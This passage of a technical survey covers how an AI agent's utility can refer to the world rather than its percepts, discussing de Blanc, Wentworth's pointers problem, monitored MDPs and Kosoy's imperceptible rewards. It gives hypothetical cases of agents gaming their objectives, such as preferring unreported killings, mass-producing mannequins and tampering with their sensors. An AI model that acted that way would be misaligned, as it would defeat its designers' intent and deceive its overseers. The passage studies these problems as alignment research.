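The translation of the model itself is less accurate. If the agent steps right from the middle of the five locations, it will certainly be in the fourth. But a prediction made through the old model gives the fourth location a probability of only about 36%, with 50% for the fifth and 14% for the middle.

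If the agent had wanted to stand in the second of the four locations, the new utilities would be 0, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0, so the middle would get about half credit. This might be reasonable if the agent wanted to be near the left end but not at it. But if a designer chose the second location because a patient lies there, half credit for the next bed makes no sense. The method gives the same utilities in both cases because it uses only how the agent moves and what it senses, neither of which includes the reason for the goal.

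De Blanc called the method ad hoc. It requires a finite number of states and fixed sensors and actions, and it is too slow for large models. He hoped others would develop better solutions and suggested studying how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes.

The designer could instead build the translation into the prior. The designer writes a coarse model that contains the things of value, and the prior includes only hypotheses that come with a map into that model. The utility function then applies to every hypothesis, but the agent can never believe that the coarse model is wrong.

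### Values that may refer to nothing

Wentworth (2020) argues in *The Pointers Problem* that human values have the same difficulty. People care about trees, cars and other people, which are latent variables in their models of the world, inferred from what they see and hear. They care about the true values of these variables, not their own estimates. They want a missing person to be living happily somewhere, even if they will never find out.

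The difficulty is that a latent variable might not correspond to anything. Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy and wouldn't be satisfied with merely believing that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do to help this person. The AI may predict badly if it uses the person's model, but a better model may lack the variables that the person's values depend on.

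Asking people for ratings doesn't remove the difficulty. Wentworth imagines that the AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. They give low ratings to worlds where mass graves appear in the news, so the AI learns to prefer killings that nobody reports. Asking people to rank actions instead would work only if they could predict the results. Observing people's behavior doesn't settle what they value either, since someone may value the happiness of strangers she can't affect.

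Wentworth calls it a type error to talk about values "actually being satisfied" outside the person's model. This seems too strong for many concepts. Wentworth himself accepts that "tree" picks out a pattern that an alien with a very different model could also recognise. And a world without ghosts contains no happy ghosts. Cases where a concept only partly fits are harder. If someone copies your best friend and then destroys the original, it isn't clear whether your wish for your friend to survive has come true. Even a complete description of the world would not settle this, because the wish was never precise enough.

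An AI could adopt the person's probabilities along with the utility function, and so do what is best according to the person's own beliefs and values. Those probabilities already reflect whether the person would trust the AI's evidence. But the AI would also have to act on mistaken beliefs that the person would never correct, for example by spending money on offerings to ghosts.

### No feedback about value

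An agent with a utility function over the world can learn from its percepts that it was wrong about the facts, but not that it valued the wrong thing. Suppose a designer's description of a healthy person also fits a mannequin, and the agent fills warehouses with mannequins. Its observations confirm that there are now more of them, which is a success by its own utility function. An agent that pursues rewards would change its behavior if its supervisors visited the warehouses and lowered the reward, though this corrects only the errors that supervisors notice.

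An agent may be unable to act on even a correct valuation. In the case of the two switches, no percept ever shows which one feeds the village. Researchers have therefore looked for settings between this one and those where the agent observes a reward in every cycle. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, by Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, studies agents that can't always observe their rewards, for instance because they would have to ask a human.

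Optimistic exploration, a common method, fails in such settings. An optimistic agent assumes an untried action is excellent until experience shows otherwise. If the agent never observes the reward for that action, it may stay optimistic and keep repeating it. *Beyond Optimism* presents a different exploration strategy that is guaranteed to converge to an optimal policy.

### Rewards that an experiment can reveal

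Vanessa Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* examines which unperceived values an agent can still learn to serve. She answers by attaching rewards to what she calls instrumental states, which are complete descriptions of how the environment would respond to anything the agent might do from now on. Two situations have the same instrumental state if every policy would lead to the same probabilities of future percepts in both.

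The reward for an instrumental state must be continuous, and the reward for a mixture of two states must be the corresponding average of their rewards. The second condition is needed because an agent can't distinguish a mixed state from a lottery over the two. Kosoy proves that these reward functions are exactly those that an experiment can measure. For each of them, there is a policy $\pi$ that is sure to stop eventually and a bounded score $r$ for the resulting history $h$, such that

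$$R(\mu) = E_{h \sim \mu^\pi}[r(h)],$$

where $\mu$ is the state at the start of the experiment. Conversely, every experiment and score of this kind define such a reward function.

The reward counts even if the agent doesn't run the experiment. In Kosoy's illustration, an agent pulls levers to shape scrap metal into paperclips inside a closed box. It can open a shutter to look inside, but this makes the machinery move wildly and ruins the paperclips. The agent should therefore open the shutter occasionally to learn how the levers work, and otherwise keep it closed, even though it can't see the paperclips it makes.

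Unlike perception-determined functions, these rewards depend on percepts the agent could have received as well as those it does receive, so they can assign value to a letter in a drawer that the agent never opens. They also apply to every hypothesis without translation, because every environment responds to actions with percepts. A designer could define the welfare of a village by a procedure for visiting it and counting the healthy people.

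Kosoy doubts that de Blanc's method produces reward functions of this kind. She suggests looking for the simplest such function that agrees with the designer's original goal, but leaves this for future research.

Her learning guarantee covers an agent that alternates between acting and measuring. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then runs the experiment before picking again. The result needs several conditions:

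- There are finitely many states and actions, and the agent sees a label for its current state. It need not know what the label means. For instance, a robot that sorts balls by weight may see which are gold and which are silver without knowing which metal is heavier.
- The experiment has a bounded expected length in every environment.
- There are no traps, so no single mistake can do unlimited damage in the long run.

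As the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1, the agent's average regret per cycle then shrinks at least as fast as a constant times

$$\sqrt[3]{(1-\gamma)\ln\tfrac{1}{1-\gamma}}.$$

The constant grows with the length of the experiment, the loss from mistakes and the complexity of the possible reward functions. If the agent looks a thousand cycles ahead, so that $1-\gamma$ is 0.001, the root is about 0.19. At a million cycles it is about 0.024, smaller by a factor of roughly eight. The corresponding bound for perceived rewards has a square root, which would shrink by a factor of about 22 over the same range. An agent that has to measure its rewards may therefore need much longer to learn.

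The condition about traps excludes death, and death also limits what these rewards can express. If an agent receives the same blank percept forever after it dies, all deaths are the same instrumental state and have the same reward. Kosoy gives the example of a robot bodyguard that could block a bullet with its own body. Its reward after death can't depend on whether the person it protected survived. She discusses giving up the learning guarantee or letting the agent consult an adviser who knows about the traps, and thinks the second approach could plausibly lead to a new guarantee.

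Permanent tampering causes a similar problem. Suppose the agent could irreversibly replace its sensors with a perfect simulation of a thriving village. No later experiment could distinguish the simulation from a real thriving village, so the two situations would be the same instrumental state and have the same reward. If the agent could still undo the tampering, a good experiment would detect it, for example by first switching off any delusion box.

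Kosoy's later theory of physicalist agents, infra-Bayesian physicalism, drops the assumption that the agent stands outside its environment. Hypotheses describe the whole universe, and utility depends on which computations the universe runs and what they output. Roughly, if a person is a certain kind of computation, then whether a universe contains people is well defined whatever the universe is made of. The designer then has to specify which computations matter. Oddly, an agent in the original theory also can't prefer that a computation not run, so it could want more happy minds but not fewer suffering ones. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a forum post from April 2025, proposes a version without this restriction.

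### What the designer has to supply

The proposals differ in what they can express, what they require from the designer and what their authors have proved.

| Input of the utility function | Differences it can express | What the designer supplies | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percepts | Those the agent perceives | A function of percepts | An optimal policy exists if the function is continuous |
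| States of the machine and its environment (Gödel machine) | Any that the axioms can state | Axioms about the environment | A proved rewrite is better than waiting |
| An environment program and the actions (Mennen's variant) | Any between programs | A utility for every program | An optimal policy exists if utility is bounded and continuous in the actions |
| States of a learned model (Hibbard) | Those the model represents | Descriptions and a way to match them | The agent avoids self-delusion in simple examples |
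| Instrumental states (Kosoy) | Those a future experiment could reveal | An experiment and a score | Regret shrinks to zero if there are no traps |

The results about the Gödel machine and Mennen's variant show that an agent chooses well given its axioms or its prior, but not that it will ever find out how to help the village. Kosoy's theorem shows that an agent can learn this, but only because her reward functions don't depend on any difference that no experiment could reveal. A designer who wants the robot bodyguard to care what happens after its own destruction has to use a wider class of functions, and must then rely on the robot's prior being right about what its sacrifice will achieve.
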